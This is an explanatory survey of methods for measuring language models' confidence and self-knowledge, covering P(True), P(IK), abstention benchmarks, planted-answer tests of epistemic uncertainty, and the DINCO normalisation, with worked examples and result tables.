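The researchers started with multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests from many research groups. They measured the model's confidence in an option as the probability it assigned to that option's letter. When the prompt listed the options with letters, the largest model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy. Calibration improved with model size, and including five examples in the prompt improved it further. It was worse when the model had to write out the chosen option in full.

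A model can do well on such questions just by comparing the options. If the options for the first US president are Barack Obama, George Washington and Michael Jackson, the model can pick Washington as the best of the three without judging whether he is correct. To remove this shortcut, the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above" on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. Accuracy and calibration fell sharply because even the largest model chose the new option too rarely.

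The model underused "none of the above" with five examples in the prompt, and still did with 20. If the right answers were spread evenly over four options, that option would have been correct in about five of the 20 examples, so the prompt would have contained evidence that it was often right.

Judging one answer at a time worked better. For each BIG-Bench question, the researchers took the right option and a random wrong one, and asked the models separately whether each was true. The largest model was well calibrated on this test, but overconfident when its probabilities were near 0 or 1.

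### From a sampled answer to the probability of "True"

In the main experiment, the model was asked the true/false question about its own answers. The experiment covered five tasks: trivia (TriviaQA), arithmetic, guessing a missing word in a passage (LAMBADA), school maths problems with written working (GSM8k) and short programming problems (HumanEval).

A program samples an answer from the model and puts it into a new prompt. With the Australian question from earlier, the prompt looks like this:

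```
Question: What is the capital of Australia?
Proposed Answer: Sydney
Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

The program reads the probability that "(A)" comes next and the probability that "(B)" does, so the model does not need to write anything more. If these probabilities are 0.30 and 0.45, P(True) is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.45) = 0.40.

The few-shot prompt begins with 20 completed blocks of this kind, each ending with the correct letter. The researchers drew the examples at random from the same test as the question, so anyone using the method needs 20 similar questions with known answers.

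A model's own answers are harder for it to judge than the options in a multiple-choice test, because a random wrong option may be absurd, while a sampled answer is one the model already treated as plausible. When the researchers had models judge each other's answers, models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models.

Without examples from the task, P(True) was poorly calibrated and close to 50% for typical answers. On arithmetic, nearly all answers scored above 50%, including wrong ones. Even so, the largest model gave visibly higher values to its right answers than to its wrong ones. Twenty examples made the values match accuracy reasonably well but improved AUROC much less.

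Calibration can improve while AUROC stays the same. In a hypothetical case, a model gives ten answers, four of them right, and the few-shot examples change only the values it attaches to two groups of answers.

| P(True) before | P(True) after | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.75 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.51 | 0.17 | 1 | 5 |

The expected calibration error falls from 0.29 to almost zero, and the Brier score falls from 0.245 to 0.158. AUROC stays at 0.79 because the order of the answers does not change. A user who has known answers to check against could make the same correction by hand.

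If the real examples worked like this, they showed the model how often answers to this kind of question are true and how far apart the values for good and bad answers should be. They did not teach it to recognise mistakes, which it could already do to some extent. Lin, Hilton and Evans had proposed something similar for their 50 examples, but they had only calibration curves for their few-shot runs. Anthropic's researchers scored discrimination separately, which makes the case for this explanation stronger. The "none of the above" result counts against a simple version of the explanation, because the examples in that test failed to correct a rate that was plainly too low.

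The condition that *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* calls zero-shot used a fixed prompt with six hand-written examples of trivia, arithmetic and gap-filling. The experiment therefore compared six general examples with 20 from the task itself, and cannot separate the effect of the number of examples from that of their relevance. Three of the six were labelled "True" and three "False", which may have helped to keep P(True) near 50%. A random sample from a task that the model usually fails would contain mostly "False" labels.

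The paper plots the Brier scores for P(True) but doesn't list the numbers. A model that gave every answer 50% would score 0.25. Small models scored much better than that on the hardest tasks, but only because nearly all their answers were wrong, so they could score well by labeling everything false.

The researchers also measured how often answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right. They were right far more often than average, and the advantage grew with model size. The researchers think larger models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them. On the maths and programming problems, answers above this cut-off were more often right with the fixed prompt than with the 20 examples, although the examples gave better Brier scores. These results are compatible because the cut-off ignores how good the probabilities are on either side of it.

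### Showing the model five of its own answers

The best Brier scores came from a longer prompt. The program samples five answers to the question, lists them all, and asks about one of them:

```
Question: What is the capital of Australia?
Here are some brainstormed ideas: Canberra
Sydney
Canberra
Melbourne
Canberra
Possible Answer: Sydney
Is the possible answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The possible answer is:
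```

The list puts the evidence from repeated sampling into the prompt. An agreement rate would show only that Sydney appeared once in five answers. A model given the list can also use information about Australia from its training, so it could in principle reject a wrong answer that appears four times. The method requires sampling five answers per question and then running the check.

Performance improved significantly on trivia, arithmetic and missing words, but less on the maths and programming problems. Long answers almost never repeat word for word, so it is hard to tell from a list of five programs whether they agree. In a separate test that supports this explanation, the researchers sampled 200 answers per question and measured their entropy. On programming problems, entropy became worse at predicting success as models grew, because larger models wrote varied programs that were all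 correct.

### Correcting models tuned on human feedback

Companies usually train a base model further before releasing it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces responses, and training makes the ones people would rate highly more likely. Anthropic's researchers tested one set of RLHF models on multiple-choice questions and found them badly calibrated. RLHF tends to concentrate probability on the responses that earn the most reward, so the model's probabilities become too extreme.

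They fixed most of the problem with a single number. The softmax function can divide every logit by a temperature $T$ before it computes probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Setting $T=1$ leaves the probabilities unchanged, and higher values make them more even. The researchers used $T=2.5$. With two options, this turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86 and 0.90 into 0.71, and leaves 0.50 unchanged. The same temperature largely corrected the calibration on three tests.

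With two options, changing the temperature can rescale the probabilities but cannot change how the answers rank. The success of this adjustment suggests that RLHF training left much of the useful information in place. The researchers warned that heavier training might distort the probabilities in ways that changing the temperature cannot correct.

Both this repair and P(True) require token probabilities. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), GPT is the only leading commercial family that still returns them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned them, but Gemini 3.1 Pro does not, and Anthropic's Claude models never have. An outside user has to estimate Claude's P(True) by asking the true/false question many times and counting how often it answers "true".

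### Predicting success before answering

The model can estimate P(True) only once it has an answer to judge. The researchers also wanted it to estimate, before trying a question, the probability that it would answer correctly. They called this P(IK), for "I know."

One version used labels like those in the GPT-3 experiments. The researchers trained a model to answer a question about its confidence with 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and hoped that examples in the prompt would help it on unfamiliar tasks. Early trials produced no major gains, so they set the approach aside, though they thought it was worth trying again.

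They instead used a classifier, an extra output added to the model. For each TriviaQA question, they sampled 30 answers. If 20 were right, the training data contained the question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". The classifier thus learned a success rate for each question, whereas Lin, Hilton and Evans used one for each group of questions. The table shows how the largest model did after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks. Neither training set included GSM8k.

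| Test | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8k | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the classifier trained on trivia ranked questions better than it did on trivia itself, but its Brier score was worse because it assigned inaccurate probabilities even though it could tell easy sums from hard ones. On LAMBADA, it gave low probabilities to everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 that a constant 50% would get. Its ranking was also poor, at 0.606, so rescaling the probabilities could not have fixed the problem. The GSM8k Brier scores overstate how well the classifier did, because the model failed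 most of those problems and low probabilities were usually right.

P(IK) responded to information in the prompt. When the researchers asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although the training had included no such articles. The researchers also tested whether P(IK) reflects what a particular model knows or only how hard a question is, as described in a later section.

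A success rate is also an imperfect measure of knowledge. Owain Evans pointed out to the researchers that a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 could be right about 75% of the time by picking a number at random.

### Examples of questions that have no answer

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether examples help models recognize unanswerable questions. They collected 2,858 candidate questions from sites such as Quora and kept the 1,032 that three annotators all judged unanswerable. These include questions about the distant future, matters of taste and open scientific problems, such as whether humans are alone in the universe. Their dataset, SelfAware, combines these with 2,337 answerable questions on similar subjects from existing datasets.

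Each of 20 models received the questions in up to three forms. The direct prompt contained only the question. The instruction prompt added that "The answer is unknown" is an appropriate reply to an unanswerable question. The few-shot prompt added three answerable and three unanswerable questions with worked answers. One of the unanswerable questions was how many 20-seat buses a class of 39 students and "several" teachers needs. Its worked answer was that this depends on the number of teachers, so the answer is unknown.

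To detect uncertainty, a program compared each response with 16 reference sentences such as "It is impossible to know". A close enough match in meaning counted as a statement of uncertainty. Yin and colleagues then computed the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "unknown" responses that were justified) with recall (the share of unanswerable questions that the model caught):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

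A model that always answered "unknown" would have 100% recall, 30.6% precision (1,032/3,369) and an F1 score of 46.9%.

Yin and colleagues found that examples helped davinci, the largest GPT-3 base model, the most, with a 27.96% improvement over the direct prompt. Examples also narrowed the gap between davinci and its instruction-tuned versions, and larger models scored higher with all three prompts. GPT-4 did best without examples, with an F1 score of 75.47% on the instruction prompt, while two human volunteers averaged 84.93%. The GPT-4 and human results each come from a sample of only 100 questions.

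Some of davinci's gain may come from copying the wording of the examples. All three unanswerable examples end by stating that the answer is unknown, and "The answer is unknown" is the first of the 16 reference sentences. A model that already hedged in other words would score higher after switching to this phrase.

The larger problem is that the F1 score counts doubt about any answerable question as an error, even when the model doesn't know the answer. GPT-4 got only 42.64% of the answerable questions right, so an honest model in its place would have expressed doubt about many of the others. A model can also recognise that nobody knows the fastest form of transport in 2050 without any information about its own knowledge. SelfAware therefore tests whether a model can identify a type of question, much as the labels in the GPT-3 experiments could reflect the difficulty of a type of sum.

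### Abstention in newer models

A later benchmark, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), tested abstention, or withholding a definite answer, on a wider range of questions. It combined 20 datasets and tested 20 models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Some models were nearly perfect on a set of questions with no known answer, the kind Yin and colleagues had used. They did much worse when a question lacked a necessary detail or rested on a false assumption. Size no longer helped, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.

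Training models to reason made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from and found that abstention dropped by 24% on average. Uncertainty often appeared in the written reasoning but not in the final answer. Experiments in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, also from 2025, indicate that reasoning models represent internally that a problem is unsolvable but still fail to abstain.

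*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared models from six families with people and still found this weakness. All the reasoning models abstained less reliably than the human participants, and they had a wider gap between answering and abstaining than their instruction-tuned versions. The models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information, but they kept reasoning after that.

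If a model detects that a question is missing information but answers anyway, a small intervention may be enough to change its behaviour. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small open reasoning model. Without any instruction to abstain, it handled 47.0% of unanswerable questions correctly. A two-sentence instruction to abstain when necessary raised this to 74.8%. Li and Gu then trained the model to behave without the instruction as it did with it, using a single problem about the cost of a payphone call with the initial rate missing. After ten weight updates, the model handled 86.1% correctly. The gain disappeared when they restored the missing rate in the training problem.

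The model was trained on the example, so the result does not show that one example in a prompt would do the same. But it fits the results for P(True), because the example changed how the model used a distinction it could already make. After training, the model also wrongly abstained on 3.2% of answerable questions, up from zero, and its accuracy on them fell from 90.6% to 87.1%.

Results on unanswerable questions alone can hide such drawbacks. *Abstain-R1* (2026) still uses SelfAware but reports only the refusal rate on the dataset's unanswerable questions, where a model that refused everything would score 100%. *Know2Guess* (2026) includes 240 questions with no supported answer among its 1,200 and warns against treating frequent abstention on them as proof of self-knowledge.

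A better test uses questions that have answers which the model may or may not know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 of these on subjects such as law, health and software, and told each model to answer only if it was confident. With $c$ correct answers, $i$ incorrect ones and $n$ questions in total, the score is

$$100 \times \frac{c-i}{n}$$

A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1, and abstaining scores 0. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is $p-(1-p)=2p-1$, which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.5. The best strategy is therefore to answer whenever a well-calibrated P(True) would exceed 0.5, the cut-off Anthropic's researchers used in 2022.

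At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that always abstained would have come fourth. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest. It therefore got about 49% of all questions wrong and scored roughly −10.

Scores have since risen a great deal. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference implies that it guessed wrong on about 12% of the questions, more than half of the 21% it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has a lower overall score, but it guessed wrong on only 4% of the questions it did not get right.

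More knowledge has raised scores without always making models more likely to abstain. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions. It gives more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. In tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer while it was unsure.

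## Planting an answer in the prompt to find out what kind of uncertainty the model has

P(True) puts a proposed answer in the prompt and asks the model to judge it. A prompt can also include an answer without asking whether it is true, and a program can then measure how far the model's own prediction moves towards that answer. By analogy, someone who doesn't know when a battle took place will accept almost any year they hear, but a historian of the period won't. Someone asked to name any colour has no reason to switch to the one another person just said.

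Planting an answer in the prompt is meant to distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty when the entropy is the same. A model may spread its probability over four words because it hasn't learned a fact or because all four are good continuations. Its next statement is likely to be false only in the first case.

### The In-Context Learning Test

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts about a Swedish lake to illustrate two reasons a model can be uncertain. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, so a model that is uncertain about the next word lacks knowledge. But even a model with complete knowledge of the lake would spread its probability over many continuations of "Vänern is", because many are correct.

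Their In-Context Learning Test begins by running the model on a prompt and recording its most probable next tokens. For each of these candidates, a program writes the prompt with the candidate attached, then repeats the prompt without it. A token that marks a new document goes before each copy. With "Finland" as the candidate, the model receives this:

```
(new document) Vänern is the largest lake in Finland
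(new document) Vänern is the largest lake in
```

The program computes the entropy of the model's new prediction, does the same for the other candidates, and keeps the lowest value. For a prompt $x$ and candidates $t_1,\dots,t_k$, with the separators left out, the score is

$$s = \min_{i} H\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x\,t_i,\; x)\bigr)$$

A low score means that at least one planted token made the model nearly certain, which counts in this test as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

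Suppose a model gives "Sweden", "Finland", "Norway" and "Europe" a probability of 0.25 each after the longer prompt. The entropy is 2 bits. Planting "Finland" raises its probability to 0.97 and lowers the other three to 0.01 each, so the entropy drops to 0.24 bits. After "Vänern is", the model gives "a", "the", "located" and "known" 0.25 each, so the entropy is again 2 bits. Planting "a" raises its probability only to 0.40 and lowers the others to 0.20 each, so the entropy is still 1.92 bits.

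In this example the model accepted a wrong country, and the test still worked. The test measures whether the model can be swayed, so it can indicate that the model lacks a fact but not what the fact is.

### A larger model provides the labels

To score the test, the researchers needed tokens labelled with the kind of uncertainty the model had. Ordinary text has no such labels, so they used a larger model from the same family to create them. They collected tokens on which the small model's entropy fell within a narrow band, such as 2 to 3 bits. If the large model's entropy on the same token was close to zero (below about 0.2 bits), they labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic, because a better model had removed it. If the large model's entropy was in the same band, they labelled the uncertainty aleatoric. They left out tokens that fell in between.

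The text came from Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, because a large model that had memorised a passage would look certain even about arbitrary wording. The researchers also balanced the two classes and the immediately preceding tokens, so that a method could not succeed by relying on patterns such as a full stop usually preceding an unpredictable word.

The labels are still only a proxy, because a fact that neither model knows counts as aleatoric even though better training would resolve it. For example, the test disagrees with the label on the prompt "Anastas Ngjela (3 March 1934 2", which seems to break off inside a date of death. The label is aleatoric because the 30-billion-parameter model was unsure how to continue, while the test pointed to epistemic uncertainty. The test may well be right and the label wrong, since a date of death is a fact. Ahdritz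 and colleagues say that the test often does badly where the large model lacks knowledge. Larger models also find regularities in text that looks like free choice to a reader, such as obscure idioms, and this shifts the boundary between the classes.

The researchers tried to get better labels from Wikidata, a database of facts, by writing prompts with either one answer ("Stockholm is located in") or many (a request for something located in Sweden). They could not make the prompts diverse enough, and the models did not respond to them as expected. The scores below therefore measure how well the test predicts another model's confidence.

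### From one marked bit to real text

Before turning to real text, the researchers checked that a language model could learn to copy selectively. They trained a small model of about 100 million parameters on questions made of bits. The first bit gave the type of question. If it was 0, the answer was a random bit that stayed fixed throughout training, so the model could memorise it. If it was 1, the program drew a new random answer each time. Some training prompts included the target question among their examples, so the model could benefit from copying.

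The paper illustrates two cases, one question with a fixed answer and one with a random answer. In both, the trained model at first gave the two possible answers about the same probability. The researchers then planted a copy of the question with an answer in the prompt. On questions with a fixed answer, the model moved towards the planted answer whether it was right or wrong, but on questions with a random answer, its prediction did not change. The experiment shows that selective copying is possible when the model has a bit marking each question's type, but ordinary prose has no such marker.

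The test on real text used LLaMA, a family of base models from Meta. This table gives AUROC scores for ranking epistemic tokens against aleatoric ones. The baseline ranks them by the small model's original entropy.

| Small model | Large model | Small model's entropy | Baseline AUROC | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 30B | 2–3 bits | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| 7B | 30B | 3–4 bits | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| 7B | 65B | 2–3 bits | 0.56 | 0.68 |
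| 7B | 65B | 3–4 bits | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| 30B | 65B | 2–3 bits | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The baseline is close to guessing by design, because all the tokens in a band have similar entropy. The planted answers therefore add information that the original prediction did not give, but with an AUROC of 0.71, the test still ranks 29% of pairs in the wrong order. The result is weakest for the 30B model. Its gaps relative to the 65B model may be fewer and subtler, leaving less for the test to find, though one pairing is not enough evidence to establish that.

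### Why the separator matters, and where the test fails

The result depends on the token that separates the two copies. In a comparison on the 7B and 30B pair, the original set-up, which uses a beginning-of-document token, scored 0.68 (a little below the 0.71 in the main results). An end-of-document token gave 0.62, and removing the separator gave 0.56, the level of the baseline. Ahdritz and colleagues reason that a fact should appear in several separate documents, while a free choice of words in one document is little help in predicting the words of the next. Without the separator, the prompt is a single text that has started to repeat itself, so more repetition is a sensible prediction whatever the kind of uncertainty.

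The choice of planted token matters less. When the researchers planted ten random tokens instead of the model's own candidates, the AUROC was still 0.61. Some of the signal therefore seems to come from a general tendency to copy at that point in the text rather than from a response to a plausible answer.

The test failed on Pythia, another family of open base models. The test's AUROC on Wikipedia was 0.53 or 0.54 for all three small models, no better than the baseline. Pythia tends to repeat the planted text word for word whatever the prompt, so its copying doesn't indicate how uncertain it is. Its training data marked only the ends of documents, while LLaMA has separate tokens for the beginning and end. The researchers suspect that this difference affects how the models use their context, but did not find a definite cause.

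Pythia's activations do contain the relevant information. The researchers also trained linear probes on the small models' activations to predict the same labels. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.94 for LLaMA 7B against 30B, 0.93 for 7B against 65B, and 0.87 for Pythia 1.4B against 12B (0.90 with a non-linear probe). A LLaMA 7B probe trained only on Wikipedia still scored 0.82 on code and 0.88 on question-and-answer forums, with labels from the 30B model. When the researchers put the ambiguous tokens back in, the linear probe's AUROC for 7B against 65B dropped to 0.83, which is closer to the performance a user would see.

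Unlike training a probe, the planted-answer test doesn't require access to activations or thousands of labels from a larger model, but it scores 0.71 compared with the probe's 0.94. As with Anthropic's models and their true/false judgements, the model contains more information about its uncertainty than a prompt brings out.

### Asking with no label, the right label and a wrong one

Ahdritz and colleagues' test needs token probabilities, but *Unc-TTP* (Uncertainty Tripartite Testing Paradigm; Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses only the model's text. It asks the model to classify a text, for instance whether a headline is sarcastic, and puts each question three times, once with no label, once with the right label and once with a wrong one.

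In the two runs with a label, the prompt presents it as the ground truth but tells the model to think for itself and warns it, "do not change your stance so easily". The researchers expected that without such a warning, models would give in because they tend to agree with users. Each run scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Listing the scores in the order no label, right label, wrong label gives eight possible patterns.

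| Pattern | What the model did | Group |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | Answered correctly every time | Certain |
| 000 | Answered wrongly every time | Certain |
| 110 | Answered correctly until it saw the wrong label | Uncertain |
| 010 | Answered correctly only when it saw the right label | Uncertain |
| 011 | Answered wrongly alone, correctly with either label | Uncertain |
| 100, 101, 001 | Answered wrongly despite seeing the right label, but correctly at least once | Uncertain |

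"Certain" here means that the model keeps its answer when another is planted, even if its answer is wrong. Certainty is therefore only part of what a user needs to decide which answers to trust. If there are only two possible labels, the user can test for certainty without knowing the correct answers, by planting each label once and seeing whether the model's answer changes. The user needs the correct answers only to tell 111 (always right) from 000 (always wrong). With three possible labels, 000 can also include cases where the model switched from one wrong answer to another.

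Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on sarcastic headlines, humorous texts and the sentiment of financial news. When the prompt contained the right label, some models gave that label nearly 100% of the time. Wrong labels lowered accuracy, though GPT-4's answers mostly stayed the same. On the financial texts, which could be positive, negative or neutral, the number of "neutral" answers doubled when the planted label was wrong, as if the models were compromising. The patterns 100, 101 and 001, in which a model's answer moves against the label, were rare, as was 011.

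The researchers compared this with sampling each answer three times. Far fewer questions counted as certain when the model also had to keep its answer despite a planted label, so they consider their standard stricter. It is also harder to interpret, because a model that follows a label described as the ground truth may just be obeying the prompt. The warning against changing its mind only partly solves this problem. The repeated prompts in the In-Context Learning Test contain no instruction to obey.

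### Uncertain questions as few-shot examples

Huang and colleagues then used the groups to choose one example for each class for a few-shot prompt. They used the same examples for every test question and compared the resulting accuracy. The table gives averages over the three datasets, in per cent.

| Source of the examples | Llama-2 | Mistral | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 67.2 | 79.1 | 85.0 |
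| Questions on which three samples disagreed | 67.6 | 79.5 | 85.4 |
| Unc-TTP, always wrong (000) | 69.0 | 79.5 | 82.3 |
| Unc-TTP, always right (111) | 68.1 | 75.2 | 84.6 |
| Unc-TTP, uncertain | 70.3 | 81.5 | 85.2 |

On average across the models, the uncertain examples beat random ones by 1.88 percentage points and the examples from repeated sampling by 1.52. They also beat two methods that choose new examples to suit each test question, by 3.27 and 2.26 points. Most of the gain came from the two smaller models. GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing on average, and on the sarcasm task it did 5.3 points worse than with random examples.

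Part of the advantage may come from how the researchers picked the examples. They tried every uncertain pattern, up to six, on a separate validation set and used the one with the highest accuracy. Random choice had no selection step, and the sampling method had only two uncertain patterns to choose from. The averages come from three runs, with standard deviations about as large as the gains. In further tests with Mistral, the advantage held for one to four examples per class. With more than eight, it disappeared on two of the three datasets.

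In five of six comparisons, Llama-2 and Mistral did better with examples they were uncertain about themselves than with examples GPT-4 was uncertain about, although some of the differences were only 0.2 points. If the pattern is real, good examples are at the limit of what a particular model can do, and difficulty for a stronger model is a poor guide to finding them. The examples had class labels but no confidence labels, so the study tested whether uncertain examples improve a model's answers, not whether they improve its uncertainty labels.

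### Suggestible models and rival answers

The same susceptibility can distort confidence scores. To obtain P(True), a user has to show the model a proposed answer, and the model may rate that answer as more likely because it is in the prompt. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call this suggestibility. A model with no information about Kang Ji-hwan might give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate prompt, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. At most one of these claims can be true, so the two probabilities should not total more than 100%.

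The researchers tested this on 1,000 trivia questions with Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. The model generated ten answers to each question, and the researchers computed P(True) for each answer in a separate prompt, then added up the values, giving less weight to answers that overlapped. A coherent model that can answer the question would have a total of about 1, and one that detects that it can't would give every option a low P(True), for a total near 0.

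The totals for questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong ranged from close to 0 to very high, and their mean and median were higher than for questions it got right. The model thus accepted rival answers more readily where it had less knowledge. Many correctly answered questions also had totals above 1, which Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute to lucky guesses. Correctness is only a rough proxy for knowledge, as a larger model's confidence was for Ahdritz and colleagues.

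Their correction, called DINCO (Distractor-Normalized Coherence), assumes that the prompt inflates the confidence in all answers to a question by about the same factor. The factor cancels if one divides the stated confidence $f(c_0)$ in the model's answer by the total for the answer and its rivals:

$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\beta}, \qquad \beta = \max\Bigl(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_{c} f(c)\,w_u(c)\,w_c(c)\Bigr)$$

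The model generates the rival claims $c$ itself. A small model trained to recognise entailment and contradiction supplies the two weights. The weight $w_u$ shrinks when several rivals mean the same thing, and $w_c$ shrinks when a rival does not contradict the answer. In a worked case with invented figures beyond the two 60% claims, the weights take their extreme values:

| Claim about Kang Ji-hwan | Stated confidence | $w_u$ | $w_c$ | Added to the total |
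|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in 1980 (the model's answer) | 0.60 | – | – | 0.60 |
| Born in 1990 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Born in the year 1990 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Born in 1985 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Born in South Korea | 0.80 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 1.50, so the confidence in 1980 falls from 0.60 to 0.60/1.50 = 0.40. DINCO then averages this figure with the agreement between repeated samples. If one of five sampled answers is 1980, the final confidence is (0.40 + 0.20)/2 = 0.30. Without the weights, the total would have been 2.90 and the normalised confidence 0.21, because the program would have counted 1990 twice and treated the birthplace as a competing answer.

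Because $\beta$ is at least 1, an answer with no plausible rivals keeps its original confidence. A model that gives Canberra 0.95 and Sydney 0.03 keeps its 0.95. The same is true of firm misconceptions, so a model that gives Sydney 0.95 and Canberra 0.03 also keeps its 0.95. The correction works on answers the model accepts for lack of a better one.

This division can change how answers rank, unlike a temperature adjustment, which applies the same rule to every answer. Two answers may both start at 0.95, but if one has a total of 1 and the other a total of 2.5, the first stays at 0.95 and the second drops to 0.38. The table shows the effect for Qwen3-8B on trivia and for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions designed to be hard for leading models.

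| Estimate | Qwen3-8B ECE | Qwen3-8B AUROC | GPT-4.1 ECE | GPT-4.1 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.240 | 0.817 | 0.547 | 0.644 |
| P(True) divided by the total | 0.171 | 0.853 | 0.164 | 0.729 |
| Agreement between ten samples | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.220 | 0.750 |
| DINCO | 0.097 | 0.879 | 0.089 | 0.786 |
| DINCO from text alone | – | – | 0.161 | 0.605 |

For GPT-4.1, dividing by the total removed more than two thirds of the calibration error. Averaging with sampling improved both measures further. More samples could not replace the rival answers, since on the trivia questions agreement between 100 samples was less well calibrated than DINCO with five samples and five rivals.

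The last row matters most to users who see only text. In that version, the model writes its confidence as a number and lists the rival answers itself. DINCO was still better calibrated than sampling, but it was much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (0.605 against 0.750). The gap was smaller with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.697 against 0.748). Users who want percentages that are right on average could choose this version, but plain repeated sampling would be better for deciding which answers to check.

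Each rival answer also needs its own prompt. A model that sees all the options together can use arithmetic to make its percentages add up to 100, which hides the inconsistency. Asking Qwen3-8B for several guesses and their confidences in one prompt gave an ECE of 0.341 and an AUROC of 0.604, both worse than P(True) for a single answer. A few-shot prompt that lists options with percentages adding up to 100 may also encourage the model to force its own percentages to fit.

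### Splitting uncertainty within a few-shot task

So far, the planted text has been an answer to the question itself. The examples in a few-shot prompt are also planted answers, and they add uncertainty. There may be too few to make the task clear, or some may be wrong.

Ling, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification for In-Context Learning of Large Language Models*, vary the examples and see how much the prediction changes. They run the model with $L$ different sets of examples, decode several outputs for each, and combine these into one distribution over the possible answers, $p_j$, for each set. They then compute two quantities:

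$$A = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j} H(p_j), \qquad B = H\Bigl(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j} p_j\Bigr) - A$$

$A$ is the average spread within a set, and $B$ is the disagreement between sets. Suppose the model predicts 90% "joy" and 10% "sadness" with one set of examples, and the reverse with another. The average prediction is an even split, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. Each prediction alone has an entropy of 0.33, so $A$ is 0.33 and $B$ is 0.37.

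Ling and colleagues call $A$ epistemic because they trace it to the model and its decoding settings, and $B$ aleatoric because it comes from the data in the prompt. *Uncertainty Unveiled* (2025), which studies prompts with many examples, uses the same labels. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) objects that this reverses the usual meanings. A user can reduce the disagreement between sets of examples by choosing more informative ones, and reducible uncertainty is epistemic by definition. The uncertainty that remains under every set should count as aleatoric, at least while the decoding settings stay the same. The objection doesn't change the calculation, but "high epistemic uncertainty" in one paper can correspond to "high aleatoric uncertainty" in another.

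Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, keep the usual definitions and plant an extra example. They add an invented question $z$ to the existing examples $D$, let the model answer it, and put that answer $u$ in the prompt as well. They then measure the entropy that remains for the real question $x$, averaged over the answers the model might have given to the invented one. Whatever entropy disappears must have been epistemic:

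$$H[p(y \mid x, D)] - \min_z \mathbb{E}_u\, H[p(y \mid x, u, z, D)] \;\le\; \text{epistemic uncertainty}$$

Suppose the examples fit two rules equally well, and one rule gives "yes" for the real question while the other gives "no". The entropy of the answer is then 0.69 nats. If the rules also disagree about an invented question, adding either answer to the prompt rules one of them out. The entropy falls to zero, so all of the uncertainty was epistemic. If the real question is instead about a fair coin toss, adding the result of an imagined earlier toss leaves the entropy at 0.69 nats, so none of the uncertainty is epistemic. The invented answer may be false, but adding it shows how the model's uncertainty would change with more information.

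The inequality holds only if the model treats its examples as a consistent Bayesian reasoner would, which includes ignoring their order. Language models do not meet this condition exactly, so Jayasekera and colleagues shuffle the examples, average the results, and discard invented questions that shift the model's average prediction too far. They describe the result as approximately Bayesian.

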